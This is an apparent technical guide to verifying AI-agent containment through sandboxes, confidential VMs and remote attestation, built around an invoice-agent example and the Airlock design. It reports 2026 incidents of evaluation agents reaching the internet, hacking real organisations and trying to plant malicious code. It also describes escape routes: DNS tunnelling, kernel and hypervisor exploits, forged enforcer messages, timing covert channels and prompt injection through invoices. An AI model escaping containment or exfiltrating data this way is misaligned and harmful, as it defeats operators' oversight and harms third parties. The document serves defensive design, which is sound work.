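# Sandboxed and attested execution environments for AI agents: how a customer and an independent auditor can verify containment

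## Why a customer would want proof of containment, and the parts involved

An AI agent is an AI model together with the software that lets it run tools, read files and use networks on someone's behalf. Agents sometimes take actions nobody asked for, so the firms that run them usually confine them to a sandbox, an execution environment that limits which files, networks and system functions a program can reach. In remote attestation, a computer's hardware signs a statement of which software the machine started, and someone elsewhere checks that statement. Combining sandboxing with remote attestation would let an outsider verify what confines an agent.

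The provider supplies the agent, the operator runs the machines, and the customer relies on the result. One firm may be both provider and operator. The customer may choose an auditor to check the containment.

Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to work through patient records, and the provider promises that the agent runs in a sealed sandbox with no internet access. With an ordinary cloud service, the hospital can check very little of this for itself. It can read the contract and perhaps a certificate from a past audit, but neither shows what is running on the machine now.

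### What the laboratories believed about their own sandboxes

Customers may worry about a provider's mistakes as well as its dishonesty. In July 2026, three capable organisations disclosed or detected agents taking unauthorised actions on the open internet, and two of the three had believed the agents could not get out.

OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models. Its first statement, on 21 July, described the setting for such tests as a "highly isolated environment" whose only network access was an internal service for installing software packages (OpenAI, 2026). But agents reached the internet and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source models and datasets. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own machines, and disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026),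 OpenAI's alert came on 19 July and its staff made the connection the next day. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) says the discovery came when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that it had already revoked them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a team inside OpenAI had seen forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July did not grasp its significance.

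Anthropic's case is simpler and probably more instructive for a customer. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, which made up three incidents, a Claude model got onto the internet and into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access, and believed this itself. A misconfiguration in a test environment belonging to Irregular, an outside security firm, had left the connection open, and neither company knew. The earliest incidents dated from April, and the review began on 23 July. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* reports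 that Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, later blamed human error in setting up the isolation guards, and that OpenAI, Meta and Google had also disclosed hacking incidents in tests that Irregular oversaw.

People tend to lump the third case in with the other two, and they shouldn't. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had switched internet access on deliberately. By the account in AISI's *Incident Report*, the virtual machines that separated the agents from AISI's other systems held, and no agent tried to break out of them. Yet in 10 of 122 runs agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst of these an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project, and a human maintainer refused it. AISI's security staff noticed odd traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began,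 through general monitoring; nobody had built monitoring to watch the test itself. AISI insists that this was no sandbox escape, and that seems right. The sandbox did what its settings allowed, and the settings allowed too much. (All three organisations say they have since tightened their arrangements.)

A provider can describe its sandbox in good faith and be wrong for months. A customer who relies on that description will be wrong too, as will an auditor who works only from the provider's documents.

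### The parts

The sandbox is where an agent's actions are executed, while the model itself often runs somewhere else. OpenAI, for example, uses isolated virtual computers in the cloud to execute the actions a model requests, such as editing a slide deck. The sandbox is therefore the first thing to check when verifying containment.

The agent's sandbox runs on a host, which consists of the machine's own operating system and its virtual-machine manager (the hypervisor). The operator controls both. On an ordinary computer, whoever controls the host can read the memory of any running program and can alter any program, including one that reports on the state of the machine. Such a report is therefore only about as trustworthy as the operator's word.

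A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor's memory and state that the hardware shields from the host. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* explains that the processor encrypts data before storing it in memory and decrypts it only when a computation needs it. The protection covers code as well as data, and is meant to hold even if an attacker has taken over the operating system underneath. A confidential VM is a whole virtual machine inside a TEE. AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization and Intel's Trust Domain Extensions are two products that provide one.

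When the machine loads software into such an environment, it computes a measurement, a cryptographic hash of the software and its settings. A hash is a short string that anyone can recompute from the same input, and changing a single byte of the input gives a completely different string. The hardware signs an attestation report, which contains the measurements and the state of the platform, using an internal key that the host cannot reach. A checker compares the measurement with a reference value, the measurement that an approved build should produce.

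The word "attestation" is also used more loosely, as on RAND's page, for assurances about a model's performance, fairness or robustness. An attestation report in the narrow sense contains no such assurances, so a customer who hears that a system is "attested" should ask which sense the seller means.

A sealed environment is a sandbox that runs in a TEE, can produce an attestation report, and has no exits except those listed in its policy.

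### Who sends what to whom

The usual names for the parties come from RFC 9334, an informational document that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the internet's main standards body, published in 2023. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, define roles by what each one produces and consumes:

- The attester produces evidence about itself. Here that is the sealed environment, and the evidence is the attestation report.
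- The verifier appraises the evidence and produces a result.
- The relying party uses the result to decide something, such as whether to hand over data.
- The endorser, typically the chip's manufacturer, vouches for the attester's ability to collect and sign evidence.
- The reference-value provider supplies the values against which the verifier compares the evidence. The RFC has a manufacturer in mind here too, but for an agent it would more likely be whoever built or reviewed the software.

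With a hospital as the relying party, the messages run like this:

> Chip manufacturer → verifier: a certificate for the signing keys in its chips
>
> Software builder or reviewer → verifier: the reference values
>
> Verifier → sealed environment: a nonce, a fresh random number that stops anyone from replaying an old report
>
> Sealed environment → verifier: the attestation report, with the nonce inside
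>
> Verifier → hospital: the result
>
> Hospital → sealed environment: the patient records, if the result satisfies the hospital's own rules

Under the RFC, one organisation can hold several roles, in almost any combination, so a customer should check carefully which roles the provider holds. If the provider both runs the verifier and supplies the reference values, the hospital still has to take the provider's word, which it wanted to avoid. Alternatively, the verifier and the relying party can be the same machine, so a hospital with the right staff could do its own checking.

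Birkholz and colleagues describe two arrangements between these extremes. In the "passport" model, the attester sends its evidence to a verifier, gets a result back, and shows that result to any number of relying parties. In the "background-check" model, the attester sends its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to a verifier. The passport model is convenient for a provider with thousands of customers. The background-check model suits a suspicious customer better, because the customer can choose the verifier.

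The RFC distinguishes trust, a choice one party makes about a system, from trustworthiness, a quality of the system that may inform that choice. Attestation supplies evidence of trustworthiness, but someone still has to decide whether to trust the system, whichever route the evidence takes.

### Keeping the host out and keeping the agent in

Much of the hardware described above exists for confidential computing, the general name for work inside TEEs. Confidential computing protects a workload from its host, while containment protects the outside world from the workload. The two use some of the same mechanisms, so it is easy to mistake a claim about one for a claim about the other.

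NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* shows that the technology's makers meant it to protect what is inside the environment from what is outside. A model's owner wants to run it on somebody else's machines without letting the administrators copy the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. So the owner ships the model encrypted, and a key service releases the decryption key only after the environment's attestation report passes the check. This is called attestation-gated key release. The model then runs in memory that the host cannot read.

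Encrypted memory stops the operator from looking in, but it does not restrict what the software inside may send out. A program in a confidential VM with a network connection can use that connection as freely as it could in any other virtual machine. The operator may also find it harder to notice misbehaviour, because the host's debugging and memory-inspection tools no longer expose the VM's contents. NVIDIA says its design does not cover vulnerabilities in the application or network connections between applications. It also acknowledges that the operator can shut the workload down at any time, which is a weakness for a customer who wants a reliable service but an advantage for anyone worried about an agent.

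The hypervisor and the operator's firewall contain an ordinary virtual machine, and the operator controls both. Confidential computing treats the host as untrusted, so the customer does not have to rely on it. But this also means that even a flawless attestation report on a confidential VM does not cover the firewall in front of it. For the customer to verify a rule such as "no internet access", the hardware must measure whatever enforces that rule.

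A measurement identifies the software that started, but an agent's behaviour after that is open-ended. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) write in *AI Identity* that attestation-bound credentials for running software authenticate "the container and not the content". Such a credential proves that a trusted process is at the other end of the connection, but doesn't guarantee anything about what the process will do next. This matters more for an agent than for a payroll program, because the same model can produce different outputs from identical inputs.

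The sandbox contains the agent, while the TEE and the attestation report let an outsider confirm that the sandbox is the agreed one and make it hard for the operator to swap it unnoticed. Attestation would have helped more in some of the 2026 incidents than in others. OpenAI's agents got out through a previously unknown flaw, and attestation would not have stopped them because the flawed software would have matched its reference value. At AISI, a report covering the network settings would have correctly shown that the internet was on. Attestation is suited to Anthropic's case, because the settings in force differed from the settings everyone believed were in force. Even there, the measurement would have had to cover the network settings of the machines Claude was using in the test, because a report on the software alone would not have shown the open connection.

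### Who distrusts whom

NVIDIA has a commercial interest in how the problem is described because it sells the hardware, but its list of concerns is sensible. The model's owner fears that the operator will steal the model. The operator fears that the workload is malicious and will attack the host. The data's owner fears that the operator will read the data and that the model's owner will misuse or leak it.

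After the events of summer 2026, the customer has reason to doubt the provider's description of the sandbox. The provider may be reluctant to show an auditor its code or its model, which the auditor most needs to see. The customer also has reason to ask who appointed the auditor and on what terms. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, for an outside analysis. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. That period includes the break-in but not the first signs in May or the days after 13 July, when agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

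All of these parties end up trusting the chip's manufacturer. The trusted computing base (TCB) is everything that must work correctly for a security claim to hold, including hardware, firmware and software. Attestation lets the customer remove the host and its administrators from the TCB, but the customer must still trust the processor, its firmware and the sandbox, and rely on the manufacturer to protect its signing keys.

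The customer also can't fully stop trusting the administrators, because they still have the machine in their building. Birkholz and colleagues warn that physical possession of a device allows a number of attacks, so a checker might reasonably trust a machine on its own premises but not the same machine on someone else's. A cloud customer is nearly always relying on a machine on someone else's premises. RAND's page, less cautiously, repeats one vendor's claim that hardware enclaves (another name for TEEs) are tamper-proof against physical access.

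## Writing down what is to be verified

When a provider tells a customer that "the agent is contained," an auditor can't check the claim until someone writes down what the agent must not reach. AISI's virtual machines held during its July tests, but agents inside them still acted against real people, so observers could disagree about whether those runs were contained.

A containment claim is a written, checkable statement of what the agent can and cannot reach, against which adversary, and for how long. AI Engineer's *Sandboxes and Execution Isolation*, a handbook chapter, advises engineers to write "enforceable claims, not a technology label" and to name the assets they want to protect, the effects the program may have, the boundary where permissions change, the trusted computing base (TCB), and any remaining assumptions, such as that the hypervisor has no exploitable bugs. A customer whose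 agent runs on someone else's machine should also name the adversary, because a sandbox that stops a confused agent may not stop a dishonest administrator. The customer should also state how long the claim must hold, because the hardware measures the software as it starts, while the data stays sensitive long after the job ends.

### Six claims about an invoice agent

Suppose a firm hires a provider's agent, running on machines the provider operates, to match each supplier invoice to an entry in the firm's accounts and list the discrepancies. The agent has to contact the firm's accounting service and the service that runs the model, so those are its two permitted endpoints. A component called the policy enforcer allows or refuses each of the agent's file and network requests.

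| Claim | Evidence that would count | What stays an assumption |
|---|---|---|
| C1. Only an approved build runs. | A measurement equal to the reference value; a code review behind the approval | The processor measures and signs correctly |
| C2. The agent can reach two named network endpoints and no others. | A measurement that covers the enforcer and its rules; a code review; tests against forbidden destinations | The enforcer has no flaw that the reviewers and testers missed |
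| C3. The agent reads one folder and writes to another. | A measurement of the file rules; a code review of path handling; tests | The firm put only the right files in the folder |
| C4. The real accounting password never enters the agent's machine. | A code review of the component that holds the password; a test that searches the agent's machine for it | The accounting service does not send the password back |
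| C5. The enforcer records every outgoing connection before it opens. | The run-time record; a code review showing that connections wait for it | No connection goes around the enforcer |
| C6. The operator cannot read the invoices. | An attestation report from a genuine TEE; a code review of how the software encrypts what it stores and sends | The chip works as designed, and nobody attacks it physically |

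*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) points out that the hardware will correctly report the measurement of a backdoored image, so for C1 the firm also needs a code review. It also needs someone who can interpret the attestation evidence, which is only as useful as the relying party's ability to understand it, as *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of confidential computing for agents, notes. The firm should also decide what counts as the build. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes a financial-compliance agent that depends on the company's own control code, a third-party language model, an adapter that tunes the model, and outside tools. The paper argues that the company must verify which of these the agent actually uses. If the invoice agent's model runs on a separate service, a measurement of the agent's virtual machine does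 not include the model, and C1 covers less than the firm probably thinks.

C2 is less simple than it looks because DNS, the system that computers use to turn an endpoint's name into an address, can itself carry data out. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) cites an OpenAI report from September 2026 of a research agent that reached an outside chatbot by tunnelling through DNS, which the network filter did not cover. Ghosh's open-source sandbox gives the agent's virtual machine no network card, and the host looks up names on its behalf. A firm that accepts another design should write down which system does the lookups and which ports the agent may use. An auditor can then try forbidden destinations from inside the sandbox, but this tests only the routes the auditor thought of, so the table also requires a code review.

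Taken literally, C3 is false as soon as the agent starts, because the program must read its own libraries. The firm presumably means that the agent can read none of the firm's other files, and should write that instead. A reviewer would then examine how the enforcer resolves paths, since a symbolic link (a file that points to another file) can lead a carelessly written component out of the permitted folder. The firm must also decide whether it wants a log of file accesses. Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026) describes a sandbox from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, in which the operating system enforces the limits on files that the user grants directly, but reads and writes to those files do not pass through the policy engine or appear in its history. An agent in that sandbox could comply with C3 and leave no record of which invoices it had opened.

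Strands Box and Tracekit Box handle passwords in much the same way as Airlock, a research prototype from Imperial College London and Microsoft. The agent holds a placeholder, and a component outside its machine replaces it with the real password in requests to the approved service. The "never" in C4 still depends partly on that service. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) warns that an endpoint may leak a credential by echoing it in a response. Ghosh's proxy tries to catch this by removing the password from responses it can read. But an agent without the password can still do everything the password permits, so the firm should also give it an account with few rights. The Australian Signals Directorate, in *Securing AI testing environments*, recommends limited permissions and short-lived credentials that operators can revoke quickly. This advice is for testing rather than production,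 but it seems just as sound for an invoice agent.

The record is good evidence for C5 only if C2 also holds. A log does not show connections that bypassed it, so the record is complete only if the enforcer is the only way out. The phrase "before it opens" in C5 may also be too broad for some systems. In Airlock, a new HTTPS connection (the encrypted kind that most web services use) waits until an outside ledger has accepted its record, but lookups and unencrypted web requests do not wait. A firm using such a system would have to restrict C5 to HTTPS or forbid the other kinds of traffic.

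C6 is the hardest to word. The TEE shields the invoices in memory, but Asad and colleagues rely on ordinary software encryption for data on the disk and the network. The model service is a bigger problem because the agent sends it invoice text through a permitted endpoint. If the provider runs that service on ordinary machines, the operator can read the invoices there even when the sealed environment works correctly. The firm can require a TEE and an attestation report for the model service as well, or it can limit C6 to what the operator could read on the agent's own machine.

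### Choosing the adversary

The same six sentences can be cheap or very expensive to support, depending on whom the firm assumes is working against it.

Ghosh assumes a hostile agent and a trustworthy host, including its operator. That suits a company running an agent on its own servers and saves it the cost of a TEE. It doesn't suit the invoice firm, because the provider controls the host that would enforce C2 to C5. The firm would have to take the provider's word that they were enforced, and C6 would have no support. *VET Your Agent* (2025) instead assumes a fully malicious host that may swap the model, invent outputs or disclose only the convenient ones.

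A firm that distrusts the host needs TEE hardware and has to accept its overheads. Bodea and colleagues measured a boot time of about 18 seconds when each agent gets its own confidential VM, and they report a limit of around 500 such VMs per server on AMD's platform. The firm also has to leave uptime out of its claims, since the operator can still shut the machine down.

Physical attacks are even harder to defend against. In 2025 researchers disclosed two, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that use an interposer, a device fitted between a server's memory modules and their slots. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both to the fact that current TEEs encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Fixing this requires new hardware in the processor's encryption engine. AMD has a feature that hides even the encrypted memory from the hypervisor, but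 the TEE.fail researchers extracted signing keys with it switched on, according to The Hacker News (2025). AMD said it planned no mitigation because physical attacks are out of scope for its product. Intel's security notice, *TEE.fail* (2025), also treats them as out of scope.

This leaves the invoice firm trusting its cloud provider in an odd way. In most clouds, as Asad and colleagues observe, the company that runs the hypervisor also houses the machine, and the security model trusts it only with the housing. *TEE Anchor* notes that a well-guarded data centre is harder to attack physically, because the attacker must install a device on the machine. But for C6, the adversary employs the guards. A firm that wants physical attacks in scope would have to keep the machine on premises it controls, pay someone independent to watch over it, or wait for better chips. Most firms will probably leave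 physical attacks out of scope and say so.

The firm must also decide whether to treat the agent as hostile from the start. Bodea and colleagues distrust each component until the system has measured it, then assume that it behaves according to its measurement, and do not defend against its later compromise. They don't trust the agent completely, since their system still checks its outside actions against a policy. But the invoice agent reads documents written by outsiders. A supplier could hide instructions in an invoice, and an agent that followed them would still have the measurement the firm approved. Assuming a hostile agent takes more engineering, because the enforcer has to sit where the agent can't tamper with it even after taking over its whole virtual machine. I think any weaker assumption is hard to defend when outsiders write the invoices.

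### Airlock's threat model as a pattern

Abdollahi and colleagues trust neither the agent nor the host, and they set out their threat model in a form that a customer could copy. Their system, Airlock, runs the agent in one confidential VM and its policy enforcer in another. The adversary may control the agent from the start, run any code in the agent's VM, including its kernel, and collude with a malicious host. The trusted computing base consists of the hardware, the platform firmware and everything in the enforcer's VM. The design also relies on the user to choose sensible rules and on a trusted verifier to have the right reference values and check that the evidence is fresh.

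Under those assumptions, they guarantee that the agent's file and network requests remain subject to the policy even after the agent has taken over its VM. They also guarantee that the agent can't directly read credentials kept in the enforcer's VM, that the host can't read or alter traffic between the two VMs, and that the agent can't change the log. Two fallback guarantees apply if the design itself fails. If an attacker compromises the enforcer, the log stays intact up to that point, and if the agent finds a way around the enforcer to the network, it still has none of the user's credentials. Few security statements describe what remains protected when the main defence fails, and a customer should ask for that description.

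The exclusions are physical attacks, denial of service, wrong outputs and misuse of authorised services. Adapted to the invoice firm, the parts that C1 to C6 leave unstated might read:

> The adversaries are the agent and everything in its virtual machine, from the start, as well as the host and its administrators. C1 to C6 depend on trusting the processor and its firmware, the policy enforcer and the system it runs on, and the people who set the rules. C1 to C5 hold from the attestation check until the firm ends the job, provided nobody compromises the enforcer. C6 holds for as long as any copy of the invoices exists. The claims don't cover physical attacks, loss of service, mistakes in the reconciliation, or harmful requests that the accounting service accepts.

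The last exclusion should worry the firm most, because an agent could mark a fraudulent invoice as matched without breaking any of the six claims. It could do so through the permitted endpoint, with the password properly substituted.

### How a claim goes wrong

Some claims, such as "a secure, isolated environment", are too vague for any test result to contradict. AWS is more specific about the servers behind its cloud, stating that there is "no mechanism for any system or person to log in". A single working login would refute that. AWS engaged NCC Group, a British security consultancy, to review its claims about these servers, and NCC found no gaps "as a matter of design". That finding covers the design and doesn't establish that a particular server is running it today.

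Other claims leave out what the permitted endpoints can do. Ghosh gives the example of a service that downloads software packages on request and can therefore relay an agent's data to unlisted destinations. The accounting service may pose the same problem. If it can email a statement to any address, the agent can send invoice data anywhere without opening a third connection, and C2 is still true. The firm should list what each endpoint will do for the agent and switch off whatever the job doesn't need.

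A claim can also be broader than its TCB can support. Asad and colleagues report that researchers extracted the root secret behind attestation from first-generation SEV-SNP chips, which let them forge reports. A firm relying on C1 should therefore name the processor generations and firmware versions it accepts. Adding detailed rules can widen the gap, because enforcing them depends on more code working correctly. Marc Brooker of AWS concedes that the TCB of Strands Box is larger than that of some alternatives and includes complex interpreters, and that a bug there could let an agent bypass the policy.

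C6 is too broad in this sense if the agent and the operator work together. The agent may read the invoices, and Abdollahi and colleagues acknowledge that an agent colluding with the host could encode data in the timing of its requests to the host's virtual devices. Airlock reduces these timing channels but does not eliminate them. The firm can keep C6 by adding covert signalling to its list of exclusions, or it can narrow the claim to an operator who has no help from inside the sandbox.

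## Building the sealed environment

To support claims such as C1 to C6, a builder needs both a boundary that the agent can't break through and a policy enforcer that the agent can't tamper with, because neither can make up for the lack of the other.

### Five kinds of boundary

A program on Linux must make a system call to the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file or a network connection. The sandbox with the least overhead is a set of rules on these calls. Linux has seccomp, which blocks or intercepts chosen system calls, and Landlock, which limits the file paths a process can use. Enforcing such rules takes almost no computation because the agent remains an ordinary process. But every permitted call still goes directly to the host's kernel, so the agent can escape if the rules have a gap or if the kernel code that handles a permitted call has an exploitable bug.

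A container adds a private view of the machine. The program inside sees its own files, processes and network settings, and the kernel caps how much memory and processor time it may use. Containers are popular largely because they start quickly and run at nearly full speed. But all the containers on a machine share the host's kernel, so a single kernel bug can still let the program escape. A careless setting, such as a privilege the container didn't need, can do the same.

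gVisor, an open-source project from Google, puts a second kernel between the program and the host. This second kernel runs as an ordinary process, answers most of the program's system calls itself, and makes only a limited set of calls to the real one. The agent therefore has to take over gVisor first and then find a flaw in the part of the host kernel that gVisor uses. The price is speed, mainly for programs that make many system calls, and some software won't run because gVisor doesn't reproduce every feature of Linux.

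A microVM is a virtual machine with nearly everything optional removed, so that it starts fast and uses little memory. Firecracker, which AWS wrote for its own cloud services, gives each workload a complete kernel, and the processor's virtualisation hardware isolates that kernel from the host. An agent that takes full control of its kernel is still inside the microVM, and needs a flaw in the hypervisor or in one of the few remaining virtual devices, such as a disk or network card, to escape. Each extra kernel still uses memory, and the operator often gives up direct access to hardware such as graphics processors (GPUs).

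All of these boundaries have had security problems. Abdollahi and colleagues cite cases in which agents escaped from containers and virtual machines by exploiting configuration mistakes and bugs, and vulnerabilities that researchers found in gVisor's network code. The boundaries still differ in strength, since a hypervisor exposes far less code to the agent than a whole kernel does. But a customer who is told that an agent runs in a microVM should still ask further questions.

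Confidential VMs are stronger than the other options mainly in protecting against the host. An agent trying to escape a standard confidential VM attacks much the same virtual devices as it would in an ordinary VM. Confidential VMs give the customer a credible attestation report. With much more engineering, the builder can also remove the host entirely from the path of the agent's file and network traffic. The drawbacks include the slow starts and the cap on VMs per server that Bodea and colleagues reported, plus dependence on particular processors.

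### AWS Nitro Sandboxes

A firm can now rent a microVM for each agent with little work. AWS launched Nitro Sandboxes on 9 November 2026. According to InfoQ's *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Put Each EKS Pod in its Own MicroVM* (2026), they run each chosen workload in its own Firecracker microVM with a separate kernel. The customer changes one field in the configuration of a pod, the unit in which Kubernetes (software for managing containers) runs programs. If a hidden instruction in a document hijacks the agent, or the agent writes and runs harmful code, the damage should stay in that microVM unless the hypervisor also fails.

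The product also has a confidential mode that releases a key only after attestation. According to *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Give AI Agents Hardware Isolation* (Cross, 2026), the Nitro Hypervisor supplies the proof and AWS's key-management service releases the key. A customer can therefore buy much of a sealed environment off the shelf, but AWS operates it and controls both the proof and the key release. This helps a good deal if a hospital is worried about a hostile neighbour on the same server or software swapped by mistake. It helps less if the hospital doubts AWS itself, because the proof doesn't come from a separate chip manufacturer.

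AWS's documentation lists three limits, which InfoQ summarises:

- A sandbox can't use a GPU directly, so a large model can't sensibly run in it.
- Each virtual processor supports at most five sandboxes, so a server with 32 of them tops out at 160.
- On servers with simultaneous multithreading, where one physical core acts as two virtual processors, customers get half the compute.

The third is probably a security measure. Two programs on one core can sometimes learn about each other through the hardware they share, and leaving half the threads idle prevents that. Cross reports that AWS charges nothing beyond the underlying servers, but with half the threads idle, a job that keeps its processors busy may need twice as many processors.

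### Where the policy enforcer sits

A microVM separates the agent from the rest of the machine, but it does not restrict which services the agent may contact. The policy enforcer does that, for example by allowing the invoice agent to contact the accounting service but no other website. The builder must also decide where to run the enforcer.

NVIDIA's OpenShell, an agent runtime in the company's Open Agent Safety Platform, has a fairly typical layout. Abdollahi and colleagues describe four components. Users deal only with the gateway, which takes their rules and credentials and starts the agents. For each agent, the gateway launches a supervisor, which enforces the policy. The supervisor checks outgoing requests against the rules, inserts the real credentials, opens the real connections and relays the data. The broker, a small unprivileged process, runs beside the agent in the sandbox. It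 uses seccomp to trap the agent's attempts to use the network and forwards them to the supervisor, and it uses Landlock to restrict the agent's file access. The compute driver puts the other components in place and blocks every network path out of the sandbox except the channel to the supervisor.

In one reported test of OpenShell, a reviewer made 416 decisions, including one wrong approval, which the policy check stopped. This is a good reason to put a fixed check behind any reviewer, human or automated, but it is weak evidence of the check's reliability, because the check had only one wrong approval to catch. An error rate of one in 416 is also more worrying for an agent than for an office worker, since a busy agent may make 416 decisions very quickly.

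OpenShell can run the supervisor and the sandbox as two containers on the same host. This adds little overhead and keeps an agent that misbehaves by mistake away from its supervisor. But both containers depend on the host's kernel, so an agent that breaks out of its container can go on to attack the supervisor. The operator can also change the supervisor or its rules without the customer finding out.

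AWS's Strands Box raises the same difficulty because it leaves some of its file limits to the operating system. That may be acceptable to a company that runs it on its own computers, but it isn't enough for the invoice firm.

Running the enforcer **in the agent's own confidential VM** keeps the operator out, and the measurement can cover both the enforcer and its rules. But only the VM's kernel separates the enforcer from the agent. If the agent takes over that kernel, it can switch off the enforcer or alter its log, and the attestation report that the firm checked at the start will not show the change.

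AMD's and Intel's processors both have a feature that can divide a single confidential VM into more and less privileged parts. Abdollahi and colleagues mention an earlier research system, Hecate, that runs the whole guest system under a small trusted hypervisor inside the same confidential VM. Hecate supports network firewalls and checks on the integrity of the guest's kernel. This kind of nesting may still matter despite its age, because Abdollahi and colleagues name it as an alternative for AMD and Intel machines, where their own design is harder to build.

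**In a second confidential VM.** Airlock puts the enforcer here, out of reach of both the agent's kernel and the host.

One option is to run the rules on a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processor and memory. NVIDIA promotes this option in Sentry, its architecture for the BlueField-4 DPU. Sentry would also keep credentials and produce audit records outside both the agent's machine and the host. An agent that had taken over every processor on the main board would still have to get past the card.

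Abdollahi and colleagues see the approach as a possible future for their own design if the card has its own attestation and a protected connection to the confidential VM. The builder must also tie the card's rules to that particular VM and leave no path around them. This last condition is the most important one to raise with a vendor, because the card can't control traffic that leaves through another port. A card that only forwards encrypted packets also can't tell a harmless request from a harmful one to the same address. To check the type of request or swap in a password, it must be able to read the request.

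### Airlock

Airlock splits OpenShell across its two confidential VMs. The agent's VM holds the agent, its tools, any subagents and the broker. The enforcer's VM holds the gateway, the supervisor and the compute driver. Agents such as OpenClaw, Claude Code and Codex can run unmodified in the agent's VM.

Before the agent starts, the user lists the endpoints it may reach and the paths it may read or write, and supplies the credentials it needs. The agent's VM has two virtual devices, a socket for messages and a file system, both served by the enforcer's VM. It has no usable network card and no disk of its own.

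When the invoice agent asks the accounting service for a supplier's recent entries, the broker traps the attempt to connect and passes it to the supervisor in the other VM. The supervisor checks the destination and the type of request against the firm's rules. If they allow it, the supervisor opens the connection from its own network card, replaces the placeholder with the real password, and relays the data. Abdollahi and colleagues don't trust the broker. An agent that has taken over its VM can forge the broker's messages, so the supervisor checks each one as an untrusted request. The supervisor's VM also accepts no connections from the agent's side and starts every connection between them itself, which leaves the agent less to attack.

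File requests work similarly. The agent's kernel sends each operation as a message to a program in the enforcer's VM. The program looks up the path inside one exported folder, without following symbolic links out of it, and checks the request with a policy engine. The engine holds several layers of rules, each for a particular user account in the agent's VM. It allows a request only if every layer for the sender's account allows it, and it refuses requests from accounts that have no layer.

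But the agent's own kernel labels each request with the account it comes from, and Abdollahi and colleagues acknowledge that this label is only a claim. An agent that controlled the kernel could presumably label its requests as coming from a more privileged account and so escape the user's narrower rules. It would still be confined to the exported folder and subject to the rules for that account. The invoice firm could guard against this by exporting a folder that contains only the invoices, the output directory and the system files the agent needs.

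#### Keeping the host out of the traffic

An ordinary confidential VM has to share some memory with the host to use a disk or a network card, because the host runs those virtual devices. A hostile agent and a hostile host could use that memory to pass data to each other. In Airlock, a trusted layer of Arm's firmware, the Realm Management Monitor, stops the agent's VM from sharing any memory with the host and sets up a region that only the agent's VM and the enforcer's VM can reach. Airlock also changes the firmware so that one VM can notify the other of waiting data without going through the host. Once the firmware has accepted these settings, neither the host nor the agent can alter them. The attestation report for the enforcer's VM also covers the settings, using a mechanism from an earlier research system, MICA.

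The additions come to about 12,600 lines of code, of which 629 are in the trusted firmware. The trusted computing base is much larger, because the enforcer's VM contains a full Linux kernel and OpenShell's supervisor. A capable agent would look for a bug in the code that handles its requests. Under Airlock, that code has a smaller attack surface than a host's kernel, but it still has to be correct.

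#### What Airlock costs

To find out how much the second VM slows an agent down, Abdollahi and colleagues took 12 tasks from WildClawBench, a benchmark for personal agents, and ran each six times in both arrangements. The agent was OpenClaw. In the baseline, the agent and all of OpenShell shared one confidential VM. These are the mean results without Airlock's logging service, which adds a further delay:

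| Tasks | One VM (seconds) | Airlock (seconds) | Change in total time | Change in system time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disk-heavy | 66.7 | 64.3 | −4% | +8% |
| Memory-heavy | 86.0 | 95.8 | +11% | +33% |
| Network-heavy | 104.3 | 114.1 | +9% | +57% |
| All | 85.7 | 91.4 | +7% | +33% |

System time is the part spent on local commands, file access, request handling and the agent's own processing between calls to the model. It rose from 15.5 to 20.7 seconds. The total rose much less because the agent spent over 70% of its time waiting for the model, which Airlock doesn't affect. With a faster model, the same five seconds would be a larger share of the total. Disk-heavy tasks showed an apparent gain only because the agent happened to take fewer steps in those runs (7.7 on average, against 8.7).

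Tests of the individual parts showed larger slowdowns. Socket throughput between the agent and the enforcer fell by 51 to 70%, though very short messages travelled slightly faster. Most file operations slowed by no more than 14%. When a program waited for each small write to reach the disk before continuing, throughput dropped by 35% and a typical write took two and a half times as long. These slowdowns would matter for an agent that moves video files or runs a busy database, but hardly at all for one that reads invoices and lists discrepancies.

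All these timings come from a Radxa Rock 5B+, a cheap development board that emulated Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) in software because no commercial processor with CCA was available. Abdollahi and colleagues call their figures a best-effort approximation. They expect the overhead to be lower on real hardware, which may well be true but is untested. They used a separate emulator to check that the design worked, but its timings don't indicate performance on real hardware.

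The 7% is less general than it looks for two more reasons. The baseline already ran in a confidential VM, so the figure covers only the overhead of adding a second one, not the overhead of confidential computing itself. The researchers also didn't check whether the agent's answers were correct in either setup.

Firms can't rent Airlock. Abdollahi and colleagues say the design should run on two CCA-capable platforms, NVIDIA's Vera and Microsoft's Cobalt. Moving it to today's confidential VMs would require cooperation from Intel and AMD, and they expect AMD to be the harder case.

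### The model as an exit

During those tests, Airlock confined the agent, but the model ran outside it. OpenClaw accessed GPT-6.1 Sol through OpenAI's API, the interface programs use to call a hosted model, and most of the new encrypted connections in each task were for model calls.

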